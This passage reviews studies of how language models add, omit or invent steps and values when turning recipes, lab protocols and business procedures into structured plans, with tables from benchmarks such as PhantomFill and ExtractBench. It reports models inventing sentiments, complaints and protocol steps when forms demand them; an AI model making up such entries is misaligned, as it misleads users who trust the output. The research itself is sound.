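Some formats leave the original sentences in place. In Cooklang, a markup language for recipes, the writer labels ingredients, equipment and times within the text. The first two lines of the tea recipe would look something like this:

```
Pour boiling @water over a @tea bag{1} in a #mug.
Leave it for ~{4%minutes}.
```

A perfect conversion adds symbols and quantities but no steps, so any added step should be easy to spot. Brach, Košťál and Ries (2025), in *The Effectiveness of Large Language Models in Transforming Unstructured Text*, tested four models on this kind of conversion, using a collection of 1,098 recipes. They compared zero-shot prompts, few-shot prompts with worked examples, and prompts from MIPROv2, a program that searches for the best combination of instructions and examples.

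The main measure was the word error rate, which is the number of word insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn the output into the reference, divided by the length of the reference.

| Model | Zero-shot | Few-shot | MIPROv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 45% | 35% | 36% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69% | 38% | 37% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 87% | 37% | 40% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87% | 42% | 49% |

Zero-shot prompts did worst with every model, and by a very wide margin with the Llama models. Brach and colleagues write that few-shot prompts were best for all four models, but GPT-4o mini did slightly better with MIPROv2 on all three of their general measures.

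Much of the gap between zero-shot and few-shot prompts may come from punctuation errors, so the zero-shot scores are not clear evidence that open-ended prompts cause hallucinations. Two of the three kinds of input in the experiment left out the rules of Cooklang. Without rules or examples, a model had to remember the notation from its training, and a misplaced symbol could count as a wrong word.

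The word error rate also combines additions and omissions, even though the software has to identify both to calculate it. Reporting the two counts separately would have taken almost no extra work.

Another measure, the token error rate, applies the same idea to Cooklang elements such as ingredients and equipment. GPT-4o averaged 1.53, which Brach and colleagues interpret as a sign of "minimal hallucination". That is hard to accept, because a rate above 1 means more corrections than there are elements in the reference, which normally happens only when the output is longer than the reference. Either the models labelled many extra elements, or the team added up separate rates for different kinds of element. Extra labels wouldn't necessarily be inventions, since a model might label a saucepan that appears unlabelled in the reference.

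The GPT models tended to include ingredients that weren't in the reference, while the smaller Llama model added fewer but was more likely to leave out necessary ones. All the models had the same format to fill in, so the balance between additions and omissions here depended on the model. GPT-4o found every ingredient in only 33% of cases, though the scorer required exact wording and would have rejected some correct answers.

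### Laboratory protocols

*Probing Scientific General Intelligence of LLMs with Scientist-Aligned Workflows* (2025), a benchmark from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, shows that giving models a list of permitted actions does not rule out hallucinated steps. For its laboratory tasks, models received background on an experiment and a pool of actions with descriptions. They had to choose actions, put them in order and fill in details such as temperatures and quantities.

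The models still inserted unnecessary steps, left out essential ones and put valid ones in the wrong order. A closed vocabulary prevents a model from making up a new kind of action, but not from using a permitted action where it isn't needed. If the pool includes "centrifuge the sample", a model can add that step to a plan for a sample that shouldn't be centrifuged.

The benchmark gives no rates for the three errors. Its score for the sequence of steps is based on how many pairs of steps are in the wrong order:

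score = 1 − (pairs in the wrong order) / (n(n − 1)/2)

The formula assumes that the plan and the reference both have n steps, and it has no term for extra or missing steps. The best model scored about 35.5%, which is odd because shuffling the correct steps at random would give 50% on average. The software must also be penalising something else, quite possibly additions and omissions, but the published formula doesn't show how.

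In one example, the experiment follows how lung cancer patients respond to immunotherapy. The reference protocol calls for drawing blood at several time points and processing each sample separately. The plan from o4-mini included only one blood draw, so researchers could not use it to measure change. A scorer that checked only the kinds of action in the plan would miss this omission, because the plan does include drawing blood.

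*Probing Scientific General Intelligence* tests something closer to planning from a goal than to copying a procedure, so an unnecessary step there isn't always a departure from a text. In *PRISM*, Hsu, Setty and colleagues (2026) compared the two situations more directly by asking five models to plan a qPCR test, which copies and measures DNA, for a laboratory robot. One prompt gave the exact volumes, the plate layout and rules for writing each step. The other, open-ended prompt gave the goal, the total volume and the robot's basic set-up, and left the model to work out the rest.

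Each model worked both alone and in a team of four agents that searched the web, planned, criticised and corrected. The average F1 score over all ten combinations was 0.85 with the detailed prompt and 0.64 with the open-ended one.

These scores appear to count criteria met and failed, although Hsu and colleagues say they count correct, extra and missing steps. They judged each protocol on six criteria for the detailed prompt and eight for the open-ended one. All twenty scores exactly match the result of counting each criterion met as one correct item and each criterion failed as one error. Meeting four of six criteria, for example, gives 8/(8 + 2) = 0.80. A protocol with one extra step could therefore get the same score as a protocol with ten.

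One criterion required the protocol to include exactly three steps for thermocycling, the repeated heating and cooling that copies the DNA. Five of the ten protocols failed this criterion with the detailed prompt, and eight with the open-ended one. This fits the idea that open-ended prompts lead to more departures from the reference, although a protocol could fail by having too few steps as well as too many.

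Structure may not explain the improvement, however, because the detailed prompt also gave the models information they otherwise had to work out. Only GPT-5 met the criterion for step format under either prompt, so the formatting rules don't seem to have made much difference. The reference was also GPT-5's own protocol, produced by the team of agents with the detailed prompt. A biologist had approved it, but using it as the reference guaranteed GPT-5 a perfect score in that setting and may have favoured GPT-5 in the others.

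### Training a model to match the reference

A score can also serve as a reward during training. *Unleashing Scientific Reasoning for Bio-Experimental Protocol Generation via Structured Component-Based Reward Mechanism* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses such a reward to train Thoth, a model that writes biology protocols. Thoth first writes each step as a short record with one action, its objects and its settings, then turns the records into ordinary instructions. The reward depends on how many steps there are, whether the actions are in the right order, and whether the objects and settings match the reference.

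The part that deals with the number of steps is

f(d) = cos(πd / 2M) if d < M, and 0 otherwise

where d is the difference in length between the plan and the reference, and M is 60% of the reference's length, rounded down but never less than 1. For a ten-step reference, M is 6. Two extra steps give cos(30°), or 0.87, and so do two missing steps. A plan with two extra steps and two missing ones gets the full 1.

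The order check catches most swaps of this kind. It gives credit only if the two lists of actions are identical, or if one contains the other in the right order. A plan can therefore pass with added actions or with missing ones, but not with both.

A further check requires at least 95% of the content of the records to appear in the final instructions. It would catch an instruction that omits a temperature given in the record, but not one that adds new advice at the end. A penalty for steps that average more than 30 words limits how much Thoth can add.

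Penalizing plans for having the wrong number of steps had a large effect. Thoth scored 53.0 on Step-MATCH, the paper's measure of whether a protocol has the right number of steps, compared with 24.3 for the model it was built on and 44.0 for GPT-4o. A version trained without the penalty scored only 10.0. Its score for matching actions, objects and settings fell much less, from 46.6 to 43.7. So training can control the length of a plan quite precisely, though the figures don't show how much of the improvement came from fewer added steps and how much from fewer missing ones.

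GPT-5 scored 18.8 on Step-MATCH, less than half of GPT-4o's score. Sun and colleagues say that reasoning models often wrote protocols too complex for laboratory use. Some of GPT-5's extra steps may have been useless, but others may have been sound advice that the reference left out. A later GPT-5 model scored very high on *StepBench*, whose judge accepts harmless additions.

A reference is only one of several valid plans, and its author chose how much detail to include. A scorer that requires the same level of detail will penalise a plan for stating steps the author took for granted. Under Thoth's reward, the three-line tea recipe would have an M of 1, so a plan that added the necessary step "Boil the water" would score zero for length. Its overall reward would also be zero, because the reward multiplies its parts together.

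## Experiments that change only the output format

Garg and colleagues compared prose, code, diagrams and graphs, but they changed the prompts along with the format, so either could explain the differences. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 come closer to isolating the effect of format, with the same input and question throughout and changes only to the form of the answer or how strictly software enforces it. None uses recipes or business procedures. In most, models fill in forms about documents, which is close to filling in a record for each step of a plan.

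### Constrained decoding, token by token

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and software picks a token. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) describes constrained decoding as a loop that runs before each pick. A program reads what the model has written so far and masks every token that the rules don't permit next.

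The rules usually take the form of a grammar. This one covers a single step of a plan for making tea:

```
RECORD → {"step": "ACTION"}
ACTION → pour | wait | remove
```

Suppose that each action is one token and that the model has just written `{"step": "`. The probabilities here are made up.

| Next token | Before the mask | After the mask |
|---|---|---|
| add | 0.40 | 0 |
| wait | 0.30 | 0.50 |
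| remove | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| pour | 0.12 | 0.20 |

The mask sets the probability of "add" to zero and divides the other probabilities by Z, the total probability of the permitted tokens. Z is 0.60 here, so the probability of "wait" rises from 0.30 to 0.50. After "wait", the format permits only the closing quotation mark and bracket, even if the model would have continued differently.

The permitted tokens change at every position. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) gives the example of an opening bracket, which is allowed at the start of a record but not in the middle of a field name. In OpenAI's tests, a version of GPT-4o trained to follow schemas matched them 93% of the time. Masking the tokens that weren't permitted raised this to 100%.

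The tea grammar is a closed vocabulary, so the model can't write "add milk", however likely that was without the grammar. Changing the second rule to `ACTION → any text` makes the grammar a format constraint, and "add" keeps its probability of 0.40. A list of everything people do in kitchens would also allow "add", so it protects much less well than a list made from one recipe.

A grammar can also force a model to write extra steps. OpenAI's developer guide describes a setting for the minimum number of items in a list. If the minimum is five steps, the mask prevents the model from ending the list before it has written five. For a three-step recipe, the model must add, repeat or split steps to reach five. A maximum of two would force it to merge steps or omit one.

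### The same question in three formats

In *PhantomFill*, Usman (2026) asked thirteen models about things missing from the input. In the main test, he gave them a social media post with its engagement counts, such as 12,400 likes and 870 replies, but without the text of any reply, and asked how people were reacting. Any specific answer is an invention, because the counts don't show the mood of the replies.

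The models answered in three formats. The first was two to four sentences of prose. The second was a JSON schema in which every field accepted either "insufficient evidence" or null (no value). The third was a schema without those options that required a sentiment from a fixed list, a minimum number of themes and a representative quotation.

The table gives the percentage of answers that contained an invention. Each figure comes from 40 trials, except the two JSON figures for Opus 4.8, which come from 53. Models are listed in order of how much they used the way out, from most to least.

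| Model | Prose | Schema with a way out | Schema with required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | 0 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 9 | 13 (refused 39 of 53) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55 | 58 | 0 (refused all 40) |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88 | 60 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98 | 90 | 90 |
| Gemma 4 e4B | 65 | 92 | 100 |
| Phi-4 14B | 92 | 98 | 100 |
| Mistral 7B | 82 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95 | 100 | 100 |
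| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The result is clearest for GPT-5.5, which made up a reaction in one of its 40 prose answers, in none of the forms with an opt-out, and in all 40 forms with required fields. It wrote in prose that the replies were missing, so it could evidently detect this.

Ten of the thirteen models made up a reaction in 100% of their answers when the format had required fields, but Usman's claim that the format causes the inventions rests mainly on one of them, GPT-5.5. The other nine are smaller models that anyone can download, and they already made up a reaction in 91% of their prose answers on average. Three of them did so in every prose answer. Among the nine, Gemma 4 e4B rose the most, from 65% in prose to 100% with required fields.

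The scoring also differed between formats. A language model judged the prose, while a program checked the JSON. A second judge agreed with the first 93% of the time. Judging errors could therefore explain a jump from 95% to 100%, but not one from 2% to 100%.

Adding an "insufficient evidence" option to the form stopped GPT-5.5 from inventing answers and mostly stopped Opus. Of the nine smaller models, only Gemma 4 26B chose the option more than occasionally, and it still invented an answer 60% of the time. A developer who adds this option therefore can't assume that a small model will choose it.

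Haiku refused every form with required fields and explained in prose why it couldn't fill them in. The explanations were accurate, but software that expects JSON will treat them as a crash. GPT-5.5 with an option to decline was the only combination that produced no inventions and no broken forms. Size doesn't explain which models refused, since Sonnet is larger than Haiku and put false entries in 90% of the forms. Usman attributes the difference to training, which is plausible but hard to check from outside the company.

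A second test used 20 customer support tickets whose phone calls nobody had transcribed. GPT-5.5 again scored 0%, 0% and 100%. The three Claude models invented nothing in any format. Haiku and Sonnet refused all the forms with required fields, while Opus returned a small JSON record of its own design with the status "insufficient_data". When Usman supplied the transcripts, all four models filled in every field correctly, so they weren't simply being cautious. Sonnet made up a crowd's mood 90% of the time but never made up a customer's words, so results on one kind of form may be a poor guide to results on another.

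### Why fixed lists invite false answers

In the ticket form's three main fields, GPT-5.5 chose a sentiment in all 20 cases, made up complaints in three, and never made up a quotation. It wrote instead that no quotation was available, which the quotation field allowed because it accepts any text. According to the paper's abstract, GPT-5.5 quotes customers it never heard, but the results for each field contradict this.

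The list of sentiments had no equivalent entry. Given a high-priority ticket from a customer who had been in touch three times before, GPT-5.5 chose "frustrated". A support manager might well guess the same, but the list gave no way to add "probably", as prose would, so the database would record the guess as a fact about the customer.

The prompt for *SO-Bench* (2025), a test of how well models extract data from images, explicitly treats missing values differently in text fields and fields with a fixed list of options. If a model can't find the value for a required text field, it should normally write "#". If the field has a fixed list, it should use the default value or, if there is none, the first value on the list. A database search for "#" can find the missing text values, but a first value used as a fallback looks the same as a correct one.

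Numbers can have the same effect as lists. In *Depth and Autonomy*, Sanaei and Rajabzadeh (2025) asked GPT-5 for evidence of a two-chamber legislature in a seventh-century document that couldn't contain any. They ran each version of the prompt 50 times.

| Items requested | Prompt allows "There is no evidence for that!" | Average number supplied |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | no | 7.36 |
| 0 to 10 | no | 5.26 |
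| 1 to 10 | yes | 0.16 |
| 0 to 10 | yes | 0 |

Letting the model give zero items helped only a little, but letting it say there was no evidence worked almost every time, even when the prompt asked for at least one item. This suggests that allowing an empty list may not be enough, even for a strong model, unless the prompt also explains when to leave the list empty.

### Enforcing the form and forbidding the guess

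In the main *PhantomFill* test, the prompt included the schema but nothing enforced it, so Haiku could refuse. Usman then ran five of the smaller models with constrained decoding, which made refusal in prose impossible. These models invented an answer in 98–100% of cases when the grammar offered no way to decline, and in every case when it offered one.

In those 200 trials where models could decline to answer, none did so for the sentiment, the themes or the quotation. Two models declined a total of 12 times, always in a field for how controversial the post was. Usman concludes that the models can produce the words for declining but avoid them where they would replace an answer. A simpler explanation is that these five models probably treated the question as answerable whatever the format, since they made up a reaction in 82–100% of their prose answers. An enforced test of GPT-5.5 or Haiku,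 whose answers depended heavily on the format, would have been more informative.

Usman also tried an instruction that told models not to infer sentiment and to say so when there was no data. In an earlier version of the task with prose output, this cut the rate of invented sentiment from 39% to 4%. When the output format had required fields, the instruction made no difference to four of six models (GPT-5.5, Llama 3.1 8B and both versions of Gemma 4). Phi-4's rate fell from 100% to 0% because it wrote null in every field, and Opus avoided inventing sentiment with or without the instruction.

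There were only ten trials per model, so even ten inventions out of ten are compatible with a true rate as low as 72%. Still, the result suggests that an instruction such as the strict prompt, which halved reversions in the business process experiment, might stop working if the output format requires information that the text doesn't contain.

### When the answer is in the text

Enforcing the schema seems to do little harm when a field has an answer, as most fields in most forms do. Geng and colleagues found that constrained decoding improved performance on ordinary tasks by up to 4%. Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026), in *The Structured Output Benchmark*, tested 21 models on questions whose answers they had checked against the source. Nearly all the JSON was valid, but the best model got 83.0% of the values exactly right on ordinary text and 23.7% on long meeting transcripts. In one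 example, a meeting set a product's target age at 15 to 35, and a model recorded 25 to 35.

Singh and colleagues repeated the meeting test on three models with the schema enforced. In the table below, the last row for each model is value accuracy divided by the share of valid outputs. Because invalid outputs score zero, this roughly estimates accuracy among the valid ones.

| Model | Measure | Schema in the prompt | Schema also enforced |
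|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Valid outputs | 86.0% | 95.6% |
| | Value accuracy | 23.7% | 27.0% |
| | Accuracy when valid | 27.6% | 28.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | Valid outputs | 77.3% | 86.9% |
| | Value accuracy | 19.0% | 21.2% |
| | Accuracy when valid | 24.6% | 24.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | Valid outputs | 86.9% | 80.8% |
| | Value accuracy | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| | Accuracy when valid | 20.7% | 21.4% |

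Enforcing the schema changed value accuracy by between −0.7 and +3.3 points, mostly because it changed the number of valid outputs. Among valid outputs, accuracy hardly changed. Enforcement therefore seems to fix brackets and field names without changing the quality of the content. The test is narrow, with 115 transcripts, and it doesn't compare a schema with prose, because every model had the schema in its prompt both with and without enforcement.

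Value accuracy would also be a poor measure of added steps, because it compares lists position by position and ignores anything beyond the end of the reference list. If a plan for the casserole added preheating at the start, every later step would be in the wrong position and would probably score zero. Adding a cooling step at the end would not lower the score.

Models can fail to produce valid output when a form is large. In *ExtractBench*, Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues (2026) gave six models 35 PDF documents and schemas with 12 to 369 fields. No model produced valid JSON for the largest schema, which covers company financial reports. When the team switched on the providers' own schema enforcement, which is supposed to guarantee valid output, the share of valid outputs across all the documents fell from 51% to 37%.

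Most of this apparent evidence against constrained decoding comes from one schema. Valid outputs fell from 107 to 77 out of 210, and 26 of the 30 lost were résumés, because the providers' systems rejected the résumé schema outright. Where the systems accepted the schema, the results were mixed. On credit agreements, GPT-5 dropped from 86.9% of fields correct to 70.0%. On research papers, it rose from 0% to 32.3%, and GPT-5.2 rose from 6.2% to 51.0%.

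Ferguson and colleagues suggest that a model having difficulty can skip a field or write null when the schema is only in the prompt, but not when software enforces every field. They didn't test this explanation separately. Their scoring method distinguishes omissions, where the document has a value and the model leaves it out, from hallucinations, where the correct entry is null and the model writes something. Reporting both rates with and without enforcement would have shown whether enforcement turns omissions into hallucinations, but the main results give only one pass rate.

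### How the results fit together

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, provide a formula that explains much of this. Suppose the prompt, the expected format and the model's reasoning stay the same, and the only change is that the mask is on. Then

P(correct answer with mask) = P(correct answer without mask) / Z*

where Z* is the product of the Z values at each token of the correct answer. Z is never more than 1, so the mask can't lower the chance of a correct answer. In the tea example, if "wait" is correct, its probability rises from 0.30 to 0.50.

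The proof assumes that the grammar permits the correct answer. If it doesn't, the probability of a correct answer falls to zero. Suppose a model puts 98% of its probability on "no evidence" and 2% on various moods. If "no evidence" is not on the list of permitted answers, the mask raises the moods' combined probability from 2% to 100%. GPT-5.5 behaved much like this in *PhantomFill*, even though that test used no mask. The model's training to follow schemas may have had a similar effect.

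The meeting test and *PhantomFill* don't conflict, because the meeting test always permitted the correct value, while the schema with required fields in *PhantomFill* excluded the only correct answer. The formula doesn't cover schemas that are too big for the model or the provider to handle, as in *ExtractBench*.

Nguyen and colleagues also separate format constraints from what they call validity constraints, which rule out wrong answers based on knowledge of the task. One task is to join the last letters of four names. The format constraint accepts any text as the answer, while the validity constraint accepts only four letters. These are the percentages of correct answers for three of the models when they reasoned freely before answering in JSON.

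| Model | No mask | Format constraint | Format and validity constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 53.6 | 53.6 | 71.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 42.5 | 42.6 | 56.6 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 87.6 | 87.6 | 92.8 |

The format constraint had almost no effect here because these models already wrote valid JSON. It helped far more when the models also had to put their reasoning inside the JSON. In that setting, Gemma 2 9B got 0% right without a mask and 35.8% with the format constraint, largely because the scoring software could then parse its answers.

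The validity constraint corrected some mistakes. Given the names Selina, Tasha, Jarrod and Maddy, one model listed their last letters as a, a, d and y, but then wrote "aaday". When the constraint permitted only four letters, the model wrote "aady".

The closest thing to a validity constraint for plans is a list of permitted steps taken from the source procedure. Requiring a fixed number of steps would be riskier. If a plan for the three-line tea recipe must have three steps, a model that adds "Boil the water" has to merge or drop one of the recipe's lines.

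### What this predicts for plans

None of these experiments used plans, so what follows is inference. SOPStruct's schema requires inputs, outputs and a category for every step, and many procedures never state them. For the last line of the tea recipe, "Take out the bag", a model could return this record:

```json
{
  "name": "take_out_bag",
  "description": "Take out the bag",
  "dependencies": ["leave_four_minutes"],
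  "inputs": ["spoon"],
  "inputs_from_dependencies": {"leave_four_minutes": "steeped tea"},
  "output": ["finished tea"],
  "category": "Information Processing"
}
```

The name and description come from the recipe, and the dependency comes from the order of its steps. The recipe doesn't include a spoon or a statement that the tea is finished. A strong model might leave the inputs empty or write "not stated" as the output, as GPT-5.5 did with the missing quotations. The category is harder to get right, because none of the five permitted values describes taking a tea bag out of a mug.

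Invented values like these are a more likely result than invented steps, but an invented value could lead to an invented step. If a model lists "hot oven" as something that baking needs from an earlier step, it also has to write a step that produces a hot oven. A casserole recipe that never mentions preheating would then gain a preheating step because of a field in the form.

A revised schema could give the model a way out and ask for evidence:

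```json
{
  "source_text": "Take out the bag.",
  "name": "take_out_bag",
  "dependencies": ["leave_four_minutes"],
  "inputs": null,
  "output": null,
  "category": null
}
```

OpenAI's system requires every field to be present, but its guide explains how to allow null as a value. The company's 2024 example, which extracts tasks from meeting notes, allows null for the due date and the owner. In the tea plan, the record for adding milk would have null as its source text. The record for "Boil the water" could quote the line that mentions boiling water, since that line implies the step.

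OpenAI's models write fields in the order of the schema, so putting the source text first means the model has to fill in a supporting sentence before it writes the step. The field must also accept null so that the model doesn't have to make up a sentence when the source has none.

A stricter version would have the model choose the source text from a fixed list of every sentence in the procedure, plus null. The model then couldn't misquote the procedure, but it could still attach "Take out the bag" to a step about milk. OpenAI allows 1,000 listed values per schema, which is enough for most procedures. *PhantomFill* suggests that the null option may help very little with a small model.

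Extra fields also make the output longer. A 50-step plan with seven fields per step has at least 350 entries. The research papers in *ExtractBench* had a compact schema but about 310 list items each, and only 39% of the outputs for them were valid JSON. Dropping a field like "category" may be better than making it optional, unless some software needs it.

An experiment to check all this would give one model the same procedures and the same instruction, and change only the format:

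1. a numbered list in prose
2. JSON with one text field per step
3. JSON with SOPStruct's seven required fields
4. the same seven fields with null permitted
5. the same as version 4, with a field for the source text

Raters who don't know what the experiment is testing would count the unsupported steps, the omitted steps and the invented field values separately. They would need to see all the plans in the same layout, so that the format didn't influence them. As a control, some of the procedures should state every input and output, because required fields should do no harm there.

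If forced invention carries over to plans, version 3 should have more invented values than version 4, but only for procedures that leave things out. If version 3 also has more unsupported steps than version 2, the extra fields are adding steps as well as details. A fair test would need far more than *PhantomFill*'s 40 items per format. An 80% chance of detecting a rise in unsupported steps from 20% to 30% would require about 290 independent steps in each version, and more in practice because steps from the same procedure tend to resemble each other.

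## Plans checked or executed by software

Counting the unsupported steps in hundreds of plans by hand takes a long time, and running the plans on a robot or in a simulator may be faster. If a plan lacks a necessary step, the run will often fail. Added steps are harder to detect this way because many plans work just as well with them.

### Making free text executable

Two of the four methods in the comparison by Garg and colleagues come from research on household robots. The older one is the zero-shot planner of Huang and colleagues. GPT-3 or Codex received the name of a task and wrote one step at a time, and software replaced each step with one from the simulator's list of permitted steps. It chose the one with the highest score:

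score = similarity(model's phrase, permitted step) + 0.3 × likelihood(model's phrase)

A second language model measured how similar the planning model's phrase was in meaning to a permitted step. The likelihood was the average log-probability that the planning model gave to the words of its own phrase. The permitted step was then added to the prompt, so the planning model continued from something the agent could do.

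A plan counted as executable if the simulator could run it without breaking a rule, for example by taking milk from a closed fridge. Ten annotators judged whether each plan would complete its task.

| Planner | Executable | Judged correct | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, free text | 7.8% | 77.9% | 9.7 |
| GPT-3, mapped | 73.1% | 66.1% | 7.4 |
| Codex, free text | 18.1% | 64.9% | 7.2 |
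| Codex, mapped | 78.6% | 54.9% | 7.1 |
| Human programs | 100% | 70.1% | 9.7 |

The mapped versions also had a more relevant example in the prompt, but mapping made the biggest difference. Without mapping, Codex's executability fell from 78.6% to 31.5%.

Annotators rated the mapped plans 10 to 12 points less correct, but the standard errors were 5 to 8 points, so the true drop could be much smaller. Mapping also shortened GPT-3's plans by more than two steps. Some of the lost steps may have been superfluous, but some were probably useful, because the mapping did badly on compound instructions such as brushing teeth with a toothbrush and toothpaste.

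An executable plan may have little to do with the task. The larger of two GPT-2 models wrote executable plans 39% of the time, five times as often as GPT-3, but mostly by copying the example in the prompt, which was for a different task. In the side experiment with written instructions, Codex's programs came closer to the human ones while their executability stayed at 78.57%, so executability did not show whether a plan followed the instructions.

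### Plans written as programs

*ProgPrompt* (Singh, Blukis and colleagues, 2022) puts the permitted actions in the prompt instead of mapping steps to them afterwards. The prompt starts with a line of code that imports the actions, followed by a list of the objects in the house and three complete example programs. It ends with the name of a new function, such as `microwave_salmon`, and the model writes the rest of the function.

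The examples contain comments, which state the purpose of the next few actions, and assertions, which check a condition and give a remedy if it doesn't hold. In this style, part of a program for tea might be:

```
# pour the water
assert('water' is 'boiling')
    else: boil('water')
pour('water', 'mug')
```

This is a neat way to handle an implied step, because the program boils the water only if nobody has done so already.

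Singh and colleagues tested the parts of the prompt on ten household tasks, with five runs each. All figures in the table are percentages for GPT-3.

| Prompt | Tasks completed | Goal conditions met | Actions executable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full program prompt | 34 | 65 | 84 |
| Without assertions | 28 | 56 | 82 |
| Without comments | 30 | 58 | 65 |
| Without either | 18 | 42 | 68 |
| Prose prompt | 0 | 42 | 36 |
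| Method of Huang and colleagues | 0 | 21 | 45 |

Comments and assertions both helped, but the team never removed the list of actions or the list of objects on its own, so the table doesn't show how much the lists contributed. Nothing stopped the model from using actions or objects outside them. The comparison with prose plans is also less clear than it looks, because a smaller model had to translate those plans into actions and some may have failed in translation. Even so, the prose plans met as many goal conditions as the programs without comments or assertions.

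For two tasks, making toast and carrying a coffeepot and a cupcake to the coffee table, every action ran in all five attempts, but no attempt counted as a success. The software may have unfairly marked some of these attempts as failures, because it compared the final state of the house with a single correct one. If the agent made coffee and then moved the pot to another table, the extra step could cause the attempt to be marked as a failure. GPT-3's plans for making dinner involved cooking salmon and sometimes adding a pepper, a lime or a side of fruit.

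A strict comparison of final states can therefore catch added steps that change the final state, as with the fruit, but not steps that undo each other, such as opening a cupboard and closing it again. Neither household planner had a source procedure in its main experiments, so the results show that constraints make steps executable, but not that they keep a plan faithful to a text.

### A cooking robot that checks each action

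In *Cooking Task Planning using LLM and Verified by Graph Network* (2025), Takebayashi, Isume and colleagues used GPT-4o to propose actions for a two-armed robot. They gave it something closer to a source procedure, the subtitles and sample frames of short cooking videos.

The system checks the actions with a functional object-oriented network, a graph that lists the states each action requires and the states it produces. Picking up a knife, for example, requires an empty hand and produces a hand holding a knife. The software keeps a record of every object in the kitchen. If the record meets an action's requirements, the action joins the graph and the software updates the record. If not, GPT-4o gets a message about the mismatch and tries again.

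With this check, the system produced complete graphs for four of five recipes, compared with one for few-shot prompting alone. The paper reports only one run on the real robot, for a beef bowl, although its abstract describes these as plans that the robot executed. The team also corrected some of the inputs by hand beforehand. With only five recipes, the gap could be partly luck, though a check on the state of the kitchen would plausibly help.

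The two most informative cases involve added steps. In one, the beef bowl video left out the onion-cutting step. The kitchen had no chopped onions, so the system added a cutting step, which the recipe clearly implied.

In the recipe that failed, GPT-4o added a step that moved some chopped ingredients from the cutting board to a bowl, although nothing called for it. The bowl was free, so the action passed the check. But a later step needed the bowl for the seasoning, and the system couldn't change actions that were already in the graph. With a second bowl in the kitchen, the plan might well have succeeded with the unsupported step still in it.

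### Building the graph once

PADME, which Garg and colleagues presented later in 2025, separates writing a plan from running it. In the "Teach" phase, GPT-4 removes headers, disclaimers and commentary from a procedure and turns the rest into a graph, much as in SOPStruct. People or language models then attach code to each step. In the "Execute" phase, an agent follows the graph and makes choices only at its decision points, such as whether a machine part has passed its test.

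The team compared PADME with four methods in which GPT-4 worked directly from the text. GPT-4 either chose actions without written reasoning, alternated reasoning with actions (ReAct), reasoned first and then wrote all the actions (chain of thought), or worked through a fixed set of questions (SPRING). The team scored each run by comparing its actions with a reference sequence. "Correct start" is the number of correct actions before the first mistake, divided by the length of the longer of the two sequences.

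| Test (PADME / best baseline) | Correct start | Exact sequence | Correct last action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipes | 69% / 22% | 64% / 7% | 87% / 31% |
| Household simulator | 74% / 65% | 62% / 52% | 69% / 62% |
| Science simulator | 44% / 36% | 16% / 18% | 74% / 63% |
| Business processes | 71% / 52% | 30% / 47% | 74% / 74% |

PADME's biggest lead over the baselines is on recipes, where the test combined many recipes into one book with a single graph of about 80 steps. The agent had to choose the right recipe as well as follow it, so some of the baselines' failures may come from choosing the wrong one.

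PADME matched the exact sequence less often than any of the four baselines on business processes. Garg and colleagues attribute its low score to the flexible order of the steps, but that should have affected the baselines too. Every exact match also has the correct last action, so subtracting the exact-match score from the last-action score gives the share of runs that ended correctly but departed from the expected sequence earlier. That share is 44% for PADME and 13% for ReAct. The scores don't show whether steps were added, omitted or reordered in these runs.

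The effect of an added step depends heavily on its position. Suppose the reference for the corn casserole has four actions, ending with baking, and a plan adds preheating just before baking. The plan's first three actions are correct and the longer of the two sequences has five, so the score for a correct start is 3/5, or 60%, and the last action is correct. If the plan adds cooling at the end instead, the score for a correct start rises to 80%, but the last action is wrong. If it adds preheating at the beginning, the score for a correct start falls to zero.

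### Do errors in the graph accumulate?

Garg and colleagues argue that a graph limits errors. An agent working from free text has to choose among A^T possible sequences, where A is the number of available actions and T is the number of steps. With ten actions and five steps, there are 100,000 sequences. Following a finished graph takes at most about T² operations. This comparison leaves out building the graph, when GPT-4 still has many ways to add a step.

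They acknowledge that the graph may contain mistakes, but say that people or software can correct these once and that the mistakes "therefore do not accumulate during execution". This is reasonable for a single run, since a fixed graph prevents the agent from inventing more steps. Over many runs, though, if an invented step escapes review, the agent will carry it out every time it takes that path, because it chooses only at decision points.

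Suppose GPT-4 adds an unsupported step to one in ten conversions, and a company runs the procedure 1,000 times. If GPT-4 writes a new plan for each run, about 100 runs will contain an unsupported step. If it instead builds one graph for all the runs, the expected number is still 100, but there is a 90% chance that no run contains an unsupported step and a 10% chance that all 1,000 do.

The graph's advantage comes from review. If a reviewer catches 80% of invented steps, the average number of affected runs falls from 100 to 20, and nobody could review 1,000 separate plans as carefully. But 80% may be optimistic, because the pharmacists in the guideline study rarely agreed on additions. A company that uses such a graph should probably have more than one person compare it with the source before the first run.

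An invented step can also affect later steps. PADME lets each step use the initial inputs and the outputs of the steps it depends on. If the graph contains an invented credit check, a later step that depends on it can use the credit score as if the check were part of the procedure.

### Translating before planning

A company could also have a language model describe the problem in a formal language and leave the planning to ordinary software. *Scaling LLM Planning* (Kang, 2025) tested this with NL2Flow, a program that generates planning problems. Each of the 2,296 problems has a few actions with inputs and outputs, and one or two actions that the plan must reach. The actions and variables have names like `a_1` and `v_3`, so a model can't rely on the usual version of a procedure.

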